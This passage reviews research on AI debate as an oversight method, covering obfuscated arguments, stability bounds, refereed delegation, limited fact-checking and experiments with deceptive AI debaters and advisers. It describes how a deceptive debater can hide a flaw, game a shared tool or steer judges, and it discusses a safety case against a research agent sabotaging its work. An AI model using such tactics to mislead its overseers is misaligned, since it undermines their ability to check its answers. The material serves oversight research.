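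The proof shows that such a Bob exists but doesn't provide a way to train one. Constructing his estimates requires access to the truth, because the method is to search repeatedly for a way Alice could tell the estimates from the truth and then correct them. Bob's strategy is also fitted to one particular Alice, and the guarantee covers his average result over many questions rather than each question.

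Bob must also know what Alice knows, and being a similar model does not guarantee that. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving says that Bob also needs some way to see Alice's thoughts or the context she is working from. For shared tools, this suggests that equal permission to search is not enough. If Alice has run a hundred searches and Bob can't see the results, she may know exactly which of his estimates are wrong.

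Suppose instead that Alice is honest and right, and her argument has ten subclaims that must all be true. Bob says that her main claim is certainly false and that exactly one subclaim is false. He says he doesn't know which one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. His story is consistent, and because all ten subclaims are in fact true, each estimate is off by only 0.1. He should give the same estimates if Alice has hidden a flaw, so any rules that reward her when she is right also reward her when she is hiding one.

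The honest side therefore needs a stable argument, meaning one where small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. A 1/4 chance of error in each supporting study is therefore the smallest that could make the conclusion certainly false, so ρ is 4. For an argument with ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10.

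The main theorem in the 2025 version contained a mistake in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found it, and the July 2026 revision corrects the definition and proof.

### How a tool can make an argument stable

If Alice is honest but has only an unstable argument, she will lose on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe way to fail, because otherwise obfuscated arguments would win. Losing also gives her a reason to look for a better argument, and tools can help her find one.

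Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a debate about a large change to a program. Bob can't find a bug, but he can see where bugs are likely and give low probabilities to Alice's claims about those parts. Alice can answer with tests that together make it likely that the program works, even if no single test convinces Bob. A code runner lets an honest Alice produce these tests with little effort, even though the tool has found no flaw.

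The tests have to be independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but they leave open whether a human judge could tell that the evidence is independent. A search engine makes this harder to tell, because ten articles may look like ten pieces of evidence when they all repeat the same press release.

Mathematical proofs are unstable because one bad step is enough to ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring such proofs to be written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and reserving prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on less exact evidence. Alice then can't hide a bad step, but she could still choose a formal statement that doesn't match the question.

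Barnes was impressed by the theory but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She wrote in reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving that the protocol does not solve the original examples. She had always wanted to know how to tell a certain kind of honest argument from a dishonest one, and the protocol rejects both. She would like a protocol that could detect whether the debaters' own understanding would lead them to the flaw if there were one. For example, a mathematician can often see quickly that a proposed lemma is wrong, but has no such intuition about which range contains a factor of x.

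She also had doubts about her own side of the argument. Her general recipe for making obfuscated arguments might not work under fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know, and the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed that the question needed more experiments. He thought most studies since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, so it is not very reassuring that they rarely report it.

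### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, to play the prover-estimator game. The models debated reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and two larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final claims.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned to play well. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator put every claim near 50%, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The largest model took four days to train for 120 rounds and did no better.

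Guan and Hou argue that the cause is more fundamental than model size, and that good incentives in theory don't guarantee that training will find the right strategy. They may be right, but their experiment is weak evidence for this. The models could hardly break a claim into sensible parts, and the estimator learned from the larger models' verdicts instead of from the rewards in the theory. Guan and Hou also kept the debates short and planted no hidden flaws, so they did not test obfuscation.

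### Let Bob pick at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims, but now she says which of them are true. Everyone has agreed in advance on how the subclaims determine the answer, for example by majority vote. If Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that one until the judge can check a claim directly.

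The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the ρ in the definition of stability. If Alice's main claim is false, enough of her subclaims must be false to change the result, and Bob can set his probability of picking each subclaim so that he picks a false one at least 1/ρ of the time.

The table applies this to a claim that most of the 99 papers on a question support some conclusion, with a 99-step proof for comparison.

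| What Alice says | Fewest errors that would overturn it | Bob's chance of picking an error | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers agree | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 of the 99 agree | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 of the 99 agree | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| All 99 steps of a proof are correct | 1 | 1% | 99 |

Bob should sometimes check certain subclaims more often than others. Suppose a hotel counts as safe if its fire certificate is genuine and at least two of its three inspectors approved it. Alice says that the certificate is genuine and that all three inspectors approved the hotel. If the hotel is unsafe, either the certificate is fake or at least two of the approvals are. Bob should check the certificate 40% of the time and each inspector 20% of the time. He then has at least a 40% chance of picking a false subclaim in either case, so ρ is 1/0.4, or 2.5.

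Bob only needs to understand how the parts of the argument fit together, even if he can't tell where the flaw is or whether there is one. If Alice is right and has a stable argument whose parts she can answer correctly, she wins whatever Bob does. If she is wrong, Bob's random picks give him the same minimum chance of catching her, however she plays. Li and colleagues therefore call honesty a dominant strategy, meaning that neither debater has to predict the other to know that honest play is best. They expect this to make training easier than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. The result also holds for each question, not just on average.

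### The price of a lie several levels down

The judge ends up with a false subclaim only if Bob picks a false one at every level. His chance of doing so over d levels is at least 1/ρ^d, so it can take about ρ^d debates to catch a lie once.

| ρ | 3 levels | 5 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 64 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 313 million | about 10^17 |

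The counting problem belongs in the first row. Alice's total is right if both halves are right, so ρ is 2. With ten levels, Bob has at least a 1-in-1,024 chance of catching a single error. With eight errors, his chance is at most eight times that, the same 0.008 as before.

With ρ at 4 and five levels, Bob needs about 4,700 debates for a 99% chance of catching Alice. That is a lot of human judgement for one question, but checking every claim at the bottom level would take about 9.5 billion judgements if each claim splits into 99 others.

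Cleverer rules can't do much better. Li and colleagues prove this for any method that treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that the method can question it but not look inside. The result holds even if Bob is honest, works with the judge and sees the whole argument in advance.

Suppose Bob and the judge ask m questions between them. Li and colleagues show that there is always some set of bottom-level answers that would change the conclusion if they were different, and that Bob and the judge have at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about any answer in that set. If two worlds differ only in those answers, Alice's claim is true in one and false in the other, but the two look the same until somebody asks one of the questions in the set. With ρ = 4 and d = 5 levels, Bob and the judge need at least 820 questions to be right at least 90% of the time in both worlds.

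The bound assumes that all the bottom-level questions are different and that every level of the argument is at least this sensitive. It counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate needs just one question from the judge, but only because Bob has already worked through everything himself.

### Tools that open the box

A tool that only speeds up the same kind of question saves time on each of the 820 questions but doesn't reduce their number. To reduce the number, a tool has to use information about how the answers are produced.

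Programs are the easiest case, because anyone who can read a program's code can use cryptographic methods to get a short proof that the program produced a certain output. *How to Avoid Debate* notes that such proofs are already in wide use. Each proof covers the whole computation, so Alice can't hide a false step in the middle, though she can still run the wrong program.

The same paper shows that if a database's answers follow a simple enough algebraic formula, one query is enough to check a computation that used the database many times, provided that the adviser has limited computing power. Any database can be converted to this form, but the converted version has to answer questions in which other numbers replace the usual 0s and 1s, and an ordinary search engine can't do that. Somebody would have to build the new version, and both debaters and the judge would have to trust it.

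The paper's other approach handles results that still hold when a small share ε of the answers is wrong, and it needs roughly 1/ε queries. Li and colleagues point out that this tolerance for errors is a special case of low sensitivity, so their bound still applies.

Human judgement is much harder to inspect. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the classical methods could work here, because those methods would require reading the code that implements a person's judgement. The researchers leave open the possibility of a weaker assumption than treating human judgement as a complete black box. The code and weights of an AI model trained to imitate human judges are available, but a proof about the model would apply to those judges only as far as the model imitates them accurately.

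Another approach is to inspect the debaters themselves. If Alice knows which step is false, Bob might be able to use a model-inspection tool to find that knowledge and learn where to look. In an obfuscated argument, Alice doesn't know either, so the tool could at most reveal that she doesn't believe her own conclusion. That would help a judge who is willing to decide on that basis, but it wouldn't identify the flawed step.

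### The gap in the safety case

Obfuscated arguments also matter to a concrete proposal for using debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, outlines how a company might argue that an AI research agent will not sabotage its work. The company would train the agent through debate to give correct answers, and continue this training while the agent was in use.

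Part of the argument is that a debate should give the same verdict as an imaginary process in which people examine every possible argument and counterargument. That process is too large to run, so the debaters follow a single path through it. With an obfuscated argument, the two verdicts can differ, because the full process would expose the flaw but the single path almost certainly misses it. Buhl and colleagues therefore list the absence of obfuscated arguments among their key assumptions. They rely on prover-estimator debate to ensure this, so they must also assume stability. Their diagram of the argument leaves the place for evidence of stability blank.

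They think a lack of stability makes the system less useful but not less safe, because it would give no answer to a question without a stable argument. But a company that got no answer to most of its research questions would be tempted to use a less careful method. Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination's protection against a debater who changes the meaning of a term from one subclaim to another. Buhl and colleagues hope that later protocols will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

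They also hoped for protocols that do not need stability, but the 2026 lower bound makes this less likely while human judgement remains a black box. They suggest two other routes, converting unstable arguments into stable ones and aiming for honest answers instead of correct ones. Nobody has measured how many of the company's research questions have stable arguments, so it is unclear how much the company would lose by insisting on them.

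## When a tool can be used only a few times

Even if a tool can settle every claim in a debate, the judge may not have time to use it on all of them. Suppose Bob's case for Bali contains 20 claims, one of which is false, and the judge can look up two. A judge who picks two at random has a 10% chance of finding the false one. If Alice knows which claim is false and names it, the judge needs only one check.

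The table shows the chance of finding at least one false claim by checking at random.

| Checks | 1 false claim in 20 | 3 false claims in 20 | 1 false claim in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 28% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 25% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 89% | 1% |
| 18 | 90% | 100% | 1.8% |

Random checks get weaker as an argument gets longer, but a check that Alice directs works just as well on 1,000 claims as on 20.

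A 10% risk of exposure can still deter a lie if the penalty is large enough. Someone who gains $100 by cheating on expenses will stop if the fine is more than $900. A deceptive debater is harder to deter, because it will probably lose the debate if it tells the truth.

If Alice, who is truthful, and Bob, who is deceptive, accuse each other of making a false claim, the judge needs to check only one accusation. Checking Alice's would show that Bob's claim was false, and checking Bob's would show that he accused her of an error she hadn't made. This works only if the tool gives the right answer, Alice has made no honest mistakes, and the judge treats a failed accusation as decisive.

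### How little a judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work in bits, or yes-or-no pieces of information. The debate query complexity of a question is the fewest bits the judge must read, from the evidence and the transcript together, for the honest debater to be able to guarantee the right verdict. The debaters can write as much as they like, because only the judge's reading counts.

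Suppose an airline has four flights with four seats each, and the question is whether every flight has a free seat. Alice says no and names a flight she claims is full. Bob names a seat on that flight he claims is free, and the judge checks that seat. If Alice is right, every seat Bob could name is taken. If Bob is right, he can find a free seat on whichever flight she names.

Naming one of four flights takes two bits, naming one of its four seats takes two more, and saying whether that seat is free takes one. The judge therefore reads five bits, and only the last one requires a look at the plane. With 1,024 flights of 1,024 seats each, the judge reads 21 bits but looks at only one seat out of more than a million.

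A similar count applies when Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob disputes one step, as in doubly-efficient debate. If each step is a simple logical one with two inputs, the judge reads the number of the disputed step, Alice's result for it and the two inputs. For m steps, the total is at most

log₂ m + 3

For a million steps, this is 23 bits, and the judge spends 20 of them finding out where to look.

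The judge can't read much less than this. Each bit can send the judge to one of two places next, so a judge who reads 20 bits can reach only about a million places. If any one of a million pieces of evidence could change the answer, the judge needs about 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that about 20 queries are enough for a million-bit input, however complex the problem is. This is a little too strong, because by their own formula a computation of a trillion steps could take 43 queries, though that is still very few.

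They also show that choosing at random what to read barely reduces how much the judge must read. For each piece of evidence that matters, they construct a transcript that fits two worlds, one where the answer is yes and one where it is no. The worlds differ only in that piece, so a judge who doesn't look at it has to guess. With a million pieces of evidence, a judge who picks at random what to read still needs to read about 17 bits to be right at least two thirds of the time.

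These results assume that debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the wrong step. This assumption makes a large difference in the five-level argument, where Li and colleagues' bound requires at least 820 checks. If Bob knew which bottom-level claim was false, he could name it in 34 bits and the judge would need only one check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how their count changes for debaters with limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models need so little checking.

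### Computers that check each other

Computer scientists already use this kind of check to settle disputes about computations. In refereed delegation, a customer who can't run a large program hires several companies to run it. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) showed that the customer can get the right answer as long as one of the servers is honest. The customer accepts the answer if the servers agree. Otherwise, the customer uses the same halving as in the primes debate to find the first step on which they differ, then runs that step again, as *Specular* (2022) describes. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) reports a prototype for Windows programs that worked on live cloud servers.

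*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to the training of AI models. Each trainer saves copies of the model during training and sends the referee a short fingerprint of each copy. If the trainers finish with different models, the referee finds the first fingerprint that differs. The trainers rerun the part of the training just before that fingerprint, with more frequent fingerprints, until the dispute concerns one training step, and then one operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee carries out that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If the trainers save 20 copies at each level, they have to repeat less than 6% of the training to settle a dispute.

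Honest trainers can also disagree. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that fixes the order, with about 60% overhead for a small Llama model. Without it, the referee could mistake an honest trainer for a dishonest one. Web search has no comparable fix, since two honest debaters can run the same search an hour apart and get different pages. The method also needs at least one honest trainer, because if all of them are dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong result.

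People now rely on such procedures when a lot of money is at stake. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that one refereed delegation protocol is used commercially to give competing parties a reason to be truthful. BoLD, a system for disputing false claims about transactions on the Arbitrum network, went live on the Ethereum blockchain in February 2025. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an attacker who got a false claim accepted there could steal about $10 billion.

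An attacker can also try to stop the honest side from reaching the final check. *Dave* (2024) considers an attacker who submits many false claims under different names. Answering them all may exhaust the honest side's computing capacity and force it to forfeit. Without deadlines, the attacker could also stall forever. Designers of these systems therefore use chess clocks, which give each side its own limited time, and require deposits for some moves.

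In *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025), the honest party uses its reward from each dispute to pay the deposits for later ones, so it can take on about twice as many disputes in each round as in the last. Starting with one dispute, it could get through 1,000 challengers in about ten rounds. A truthful debater who has to answer 20 dubious claims with one search has a similar problem, but winning one exchange doesn't usually earn it more searches.

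### One check and no opponent

Without an opponent to point out the false claim, the judge has to decide what to check. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) models a speaker who knows two facts and a listener who can check only one. For example, an employer wants to hire an applicant only if he did well in both previous jobs, but has time to call only one former employer. The applicant wants the job either way.

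Suppose Carla did well in both jobs, Dan only in the first and Erik only in the second. If the new employer always calls the first job, Dan gets hired by mistake. If the employer tosses a coin to decide which job to call, Dan and Erik each have a 50% chance of being hired. If the employer rejects everybody, Carla is wrongly rejected. In each case, the three applicants' chances of a wrong decision add up to one. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can bring the total below one, because Dan and Erik can both say whatever Carla would say, and each matches her on one of the two facts.

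Their model doesn't include an informed opponent, who would solve this problem. A rival who knows that Dan did badly in his second job can tell the employer to call about that job. If the rival accuses Carla, the call will show that the accusation is false. The employer can then make the right decision about all three applicants with one call each.

When there is no opponent, the best rule depends on how much one fact reveals. Suppose an applicant has two scores, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the employer wants a total of at least 1. If the employer checks one score and requires at least 1/2, the decision is wrong a quarter of the time. Asking the applicant for both scores and checking one at random does no better. If the employer instead asks the applicant to prove that one of the scores is at least 2/3, the decision is wrong one time in six, the lowest error rate any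 rule can achieve.

In other cases, checking at random is best. Suppose a lawyer says that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can question only one of them. Neither testimony alone proves a contradiction. The judge should ask the lawyer what each witness said, then question one of them at random. If each testimony is equally likely to take any of ten forms, this rule fails 5% of the time, compared with 9% for the best rule that doesn't use chance.

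When there are two facts and the listener can check only one, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. Let δ be the share of speakers whose request is justified. Rejecting everybody gives an error rate of δ. Checking one of the speaker's two claims at random, and accepting the request if that claim is true, gives an error rate of at most (1 − δ)/2, because a liar must misstate at least one fact and so is caught at least half the time. The listener can use whichever rule has the lower error rate, and the worst case is δ = 1/3, where both rates are 1/3.

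### When one check can reveal everything

In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, Carroll and Egorov (2019) found cases in which checking one of two facts reveals both. In one example, an employer wants to know a programmer's combined skill in maths and coding but can test only one. The programmer names a probability p, and the employer gives the maths test with probability p and the coding test otherwise. An honest programmer sets p to maths skill divided by total skill.

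Suppose the programmer has a maths skill of 0.6 and a coding skill of 0.2, so the honest p is 0.75. After a maths test, the employer sees 0.6 and divides it by 0.75 to get the total, 0.8. After a coding test, the employer divides 0.2 by 0.25 and also gets 0.8. The table shows what happens if the programmer names a different p.

| p | Estimated total after maths test | Estimated total after coding test | Average |
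|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 (honest) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.80 |

A false report can make the programmer look better on one test, but the other test cancels the gain. If pay is proportional to the employer's estimate, the programmer gains nothing on average by lying.

This fails if the programmer needs an estimate of at least 1 to get the job. An honest report leads to an estimate of 0.8 and certain rejection, while a p of 0.5 gives an even chance of being hired. Carroll and Egorov prove that one check can reveal everything if each skill adds less to the reward when the other skill is better, but not if it adds strictly more. A debate verdict is usually like the hiring decision, because a debater with a weak case has little to lose by gambling. Carroll and Egorov's method also requires the judge to commit in advance to a rule for choosing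 what to check.

People don't always use their one check well. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) had pairs of people play a version of Glazer and Rubinstein's game. The sender saw two numbers from 1 to 9 and wanted the receiver to accept them, but the receiver was supposed to accept only if the numbers added up to at least 11. The receiver's best rule is to accept if either number is at least 7, which gives the wrong answer for 15 of the 81 pairs.

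In one version of the game, the receiver chose which number to check, and in the other, the sender chose which number to reveal. Senders usually exaggerated the smaller number. In both versions, receivers earned less than they would have by following the best rule. Giving the sender control did not significantly change receivers' earnings, and Burdea and colleagues conclude that receivers lost nothing by it. A judge may therefore not need to control the tool, but this game had no opponent who could have pointed to the exaggerated number.

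### An oracle that made judges worse

A 2026 experiment found that limited verification can hurt debate oversight. It gave AI judges a few checks and let them choose what to ask. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, then generated 106 questions about them, so no judge could know the answers from training. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened an alliance. The blockade had strengthened the alliance by forcing it to develop iron smelting, while the alliance's rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The deceptive debater had to argue that the blockade had weakened the alliance by cutting off its tin supply and forcing it to develop an inferior substitute at great cost.

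Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated with access to the description, making three statements each. The judge, either another copy of that model or the smaller Llama 3 8B, saw only their statements. It could then ask an oracle, a separate copy of the larger model, whether the description supported a particular claim. The oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". Only the judge could use it, so it wasn't a shared tool.

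Three debates on each question gave 318 transcripts. Both judges ruled on them with a budget of zero, one, two or five questions. The larger judge also ruled on 39 debates with 20 questions, which made the text too long for the smaller judge to handle. The table shows how often the deceptive debater won.

| Questions allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
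| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not run |

Both judges did best with no questions, except for the larger judge's result at 20 questions, which came from a small sample. The experimenter read the debates that a judge had got right without questions but wrong with them, and found two main causes of these errors.

In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the oracle rejected a claim by the truthful debater that was true or close to true. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid but not whether anyone disputed it. The oracle should have answered "not addressed" but answered "no", and the judge took this as evidence against the truthful debater.

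In about 80% of its cases, the smaller judge made the mistake mentioned earlier, siding with the deceptive debater after the oracle confirmed a true but irrelevant claim. A perfect oracle would have given the same answer, so only a better question or better reasoning could have prevented the mistake.

The judges gave too much weight to single answers from the oracle. Both debaters have read the text and mostly say true things, so suppose the oracle would confirm 90% of a truthful debater's claims and 80% of a deceptive debater's (these numbers are invented). A "yes" should then multiply the odds that the speaker is truthful by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and a "no" by 0.1/0.2, or one half. A judge who starts out 98% sure that Alice is right should still be 96% sure after the oracle rejects one of her claims.

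The larger judge also had little room to improve. Without questions, it was wrong in about six of the 318 debates, so checking could correct at most six verdicts but could make 312 correct ones wrong. With one question, it was wrong in about 28, so the oracle's answers turned at least 22 correct verdicts into wrong ones. If the deceptive debaters had won half of the debates without questions, the same oracle might have helped.

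### How much the experiment proves

The evidence that a few checks can hurt is fairly good for the larger judge and weak for the smaller one. With the 106 questions as the sample size, the larger judge's rise from 1.9% to 8.8% is a little over two standard errors, where one standard error is the typical size of a chance difference. Using all 318 verdicts would give about four, but the three debates on each question are not independent. The smaller judge's largest rise, from 18.6% to 26.1%, is 2.3 standard errors counting verdicts but only 1.3 counting questions, so it could easily be chance. Each budget was tested on the same transcripts, which should make the comparison more precise than this rough calculation suggests, though the published rates don't show by how much.

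The perfect score at 20 questions could be due to chance. If the deceptive debater's true win rate were still 5.3%, it would win none of 39 debates about 12% of the time. A judge with 20 answers plausibly pays less attention to one misleading answer, but the experiment can't establish this.

The models were also small and old by the standards of late 2026. The experimenter expects stronger models to choose better questions and make fewer bad inferences, and blames the over-literal answers partly on the experiment's design. But people also misread fact checks, so a stronger judge may not avoid the problem completely.

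The debaters never saw the oracle's answers. Alice couldn't explain that it didn't matter whether anyone disputed the penalty, or tell the judge which of Bob's claims to check. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a judge uses the oracle a few times after the debate, without the help from debaters that makes a single check so powerful in theory.

Debaters may also change what they say if they know that the judge will check it. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models one sender addressing many people who can pay to verify the message. When verification gets cheaper, the sender chooses a less informative message, because messages that leave people with extreme beliefs attract more checks. In a debate, Bob could similarly learn to avoid strong claims that the judge would want to look up.

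In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposed a different rule that could limit the damage from an unreliable oracle. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob may replace a small share, ε, of the oracle's answers with whatever he likes. When both have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument would survive errors in any ε of the answers. She therefore couldn't rest her whole case on the wording of one sentence about a penalty.

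This proposal is untested, and whether it works depends on which set of questions ε is a share of. If ε is a share of all the questions people normally ask, Bob might replace every answer that matters in one unusual debate. A commenter on the proposal raised this problem with the example of predicting whether a computer program will ever stop. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny share of the answers about all programs, so Bob could change them all without exceeding his limit.

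### Who spends the budget

A debater can also use up a shared tool to keep it from the opponent. A commenter on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues noticed this problem in their untested version of cross-examination for teams of two. In that version, a debater can challenge an opponent's answer, and the challenger's team wins if the challenger's partner can tell that answer apart from the one the opponent's partner gives. The commenter argued that if the rules allow only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team might use it as soon as possible so that the honest team can't.

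Making a team lose the debate after a wrong guess may not prevent baseless challenges. A partner who guesses blindly between two answers is right half the time, so a team that expects to win only 30% of the time can raise its chances to 50% with such a challenge. A challenge also lets the partner read the debate so far, which may be useful even if the challenge is pointless. The commenter concluded that a team should have almost no chance of winning with a baseless challenge.

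Another commenter suggested yes-or-no questions. Alice would win outright if Bob and his partner gave different answers, so her own partner wouldn't need to guess, and Bob could still challenge her later. But Alice might ask something so obscure that two honest people would disagree about it. Bob and his partner could also agree to answer "yes" to everything. One reply was to reverse the wording at random, so that one partner hears "Is the animal a dog?" and the other hears "Is it not a dog?" Nobody in the discussion reported testing any of these rules.

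The same problem can arise with a search engine or code runner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice wins 90% of debates if she can use the tool and 60% if nobody can. If the debaters share a single use, Bob can raise his chance of winning from 10% to 40% by searching for something pointless before she gets a turn. Both have equal permission to use the tool, but whoever moves first can decide whether the other gets to.

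Separate allowances would remove this incentive, because Bob could waste only his own search. Chess clocks do the same for time in the blockchain disputes. But the judge would have more results to read, and Bob could still use his search to confirm something true but misleading.

The alternative is to penalise wasted use. The penalty is severe in the protocol that Holland and colleagues analyse, where Bob loses the debate if he disputes an estimate that turns out to be accurate enough. He gains nothing by disputing a correct step, and Alice has no check of her own for him to use up. The proof for this protocol assumes that Bob can recognise a bad step and that the judge can sample the oracle many times.

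A severe penalty also discourages an honest debater who knows that something is wrong but not where. Suppose Alice knows that one of Bob's 20 claims is false and has to pick one to check at random. If catching him would raise her chance of winning from 60% to 100%, a check with a 5% chance of success adds two percentage points on average. She should therefore not risk it if a wrong guess would lower her chance of winning by more than about two points. But when the debaters share a single use of the tool, Bob gains 30 points by wasting it, so only a penalty of more than 30 points would stop him. Any penalty large enough to stop Bob would also deter Alice from guessing. With separate allowances, Bob gains nothing by wasting his own, so the penalty can be small or zero.

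## Experiments with checked quotations and search

Quotation checkers and lists of sources make it harder for debaters to invent evidence, and researchers have run debates with such safeguards since 2018. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debaters trained to win, explains that these debaters have to back up factual claims with something the judge can check, such as a link to a paper or a program to run, because otherwise they might make things up.

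It is harder to find out whether genuine evidence still misleads, because experiments that give the judge evidence usually also add an opponent. The two effects can be roughly separated by comparing studies in which judges heard an opponent but nobody had sources with studies in which people could search the web but heard no opponent.

### From pixels to quotations

In the digit game of 2018, the truthful debater's win rate was almost 30 points higher than the judge's accuracy with random pixels. This comparison overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge chose among ten digits with random pixels but only two in the debates. The version in which the deceiver could change its answer is a fairer comparison, since the truthful debater had to beat all nine other digits. In that version, letting two opponents choose the pixels still helped by about 15 points.

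Later experiments replaced pixels with quotations from a story that the judge had not read. Carro and colleagues note in their review of the field that early attempts with short debates did not make judges more accurate. In the longer debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges' accuracy was ten points higher than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues then used AI debaters. AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they answered without help.

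Genuine quotations did not stop a lone adviser from misleading judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), discussing the results of Michael and colleagues, attributes many of the judges' mistakes in these consultancies to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage.

Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to subjects such as mathematics and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate helped less there and did not reliably beat a judge who answered alone. Quoting a mathematics problem only repeats what the judge can already read. Part of the success of the reading debates therefore came from quotations that showed the judge pieces of a story they had not read.

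None of these headline comparisons isolates the effect of the quotation checker. Consultancy keeps the checker but removes the opponent, while the unaided-judge condition removes the arguments, the opponent and the quotations together. Measuring the checker's effect would require rerunning the same debates without the "verified" labels and letting the deceptive debater invent quotations. The truthful debater could still deny that the words were in the story, but the judge would have no way to tell who was right.

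### Debates about COVID-19

Michael and colleagues point out that the judges in the reading debates had no strong opinions about the stories, but most people have opinions about vaccines and masks. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, tested debate on judges with such opinions and gave the debaters sources to cite.

The researchers chose 121 claims about COVID-19 from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Each judge said whether a claim was true, read three rounds of argument with a chance to ask questions, and then answered again. Copies of GPT-4o served as the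 debaters and the lone advisers in the consultancies. The researchers told the advisers that winning mattered more than "absolute honesty".

The table shows how often the judges were right in the 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
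| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were about ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Most of this difference came from the mainstream judges. For the sceptics, the gap was under five points and could be due to chance.

The consultancies also allow a direct comparison between advisers who argued for the truth and those who argued for a falsehood. The numbers of judges in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

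| Judge's first answer | Adviser's side | Sessions | Judges right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 135 | 121 (89.6%) |
| Right | False | 140 | 69 (49.3%) |
| Wrong | True | 83 | 62 (74.7%) |
| Wrong | False | 90 | 17 (18.9%) |

Truthful advisers persuaded 74.7% of the judges who disagreed with them, compared with 50.7% for deceptive advisers, so the truth was easier to argue for by this measure. But deceptive advisers changed more judges' answers in total, because most judges had started with the right answer. They moved 71 judges from a right answer to a wrong one, while truthful advisers moved 62 from a wrong answer to the right one.

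The totals for each side look even less favourable to the truth. Among judges assigned a truthful adviser, 62% agreed with its side before the consultancy and 84% agreed afterwards. Among those assigned a deceptive adviser, the share rose from 39% to 63%. Both kinds of adviser gained a little over 20 points, so truthful advisers kept their initial lead but did not extend it. The comparison is a little harsh on truthful advisers, who had less room to improve. Even so, it shows that an adviser with sources can help a false claim about as much as a true one when nobody argues back.

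### What the opponent prevented

The opponent in a debate raised the mainstream judges' accuracy almost entirely by keeping them from abandoning right answers, rather than by correcting wrong ones. These judges switched from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. They switched from wrong to right in about 15.5% of both.

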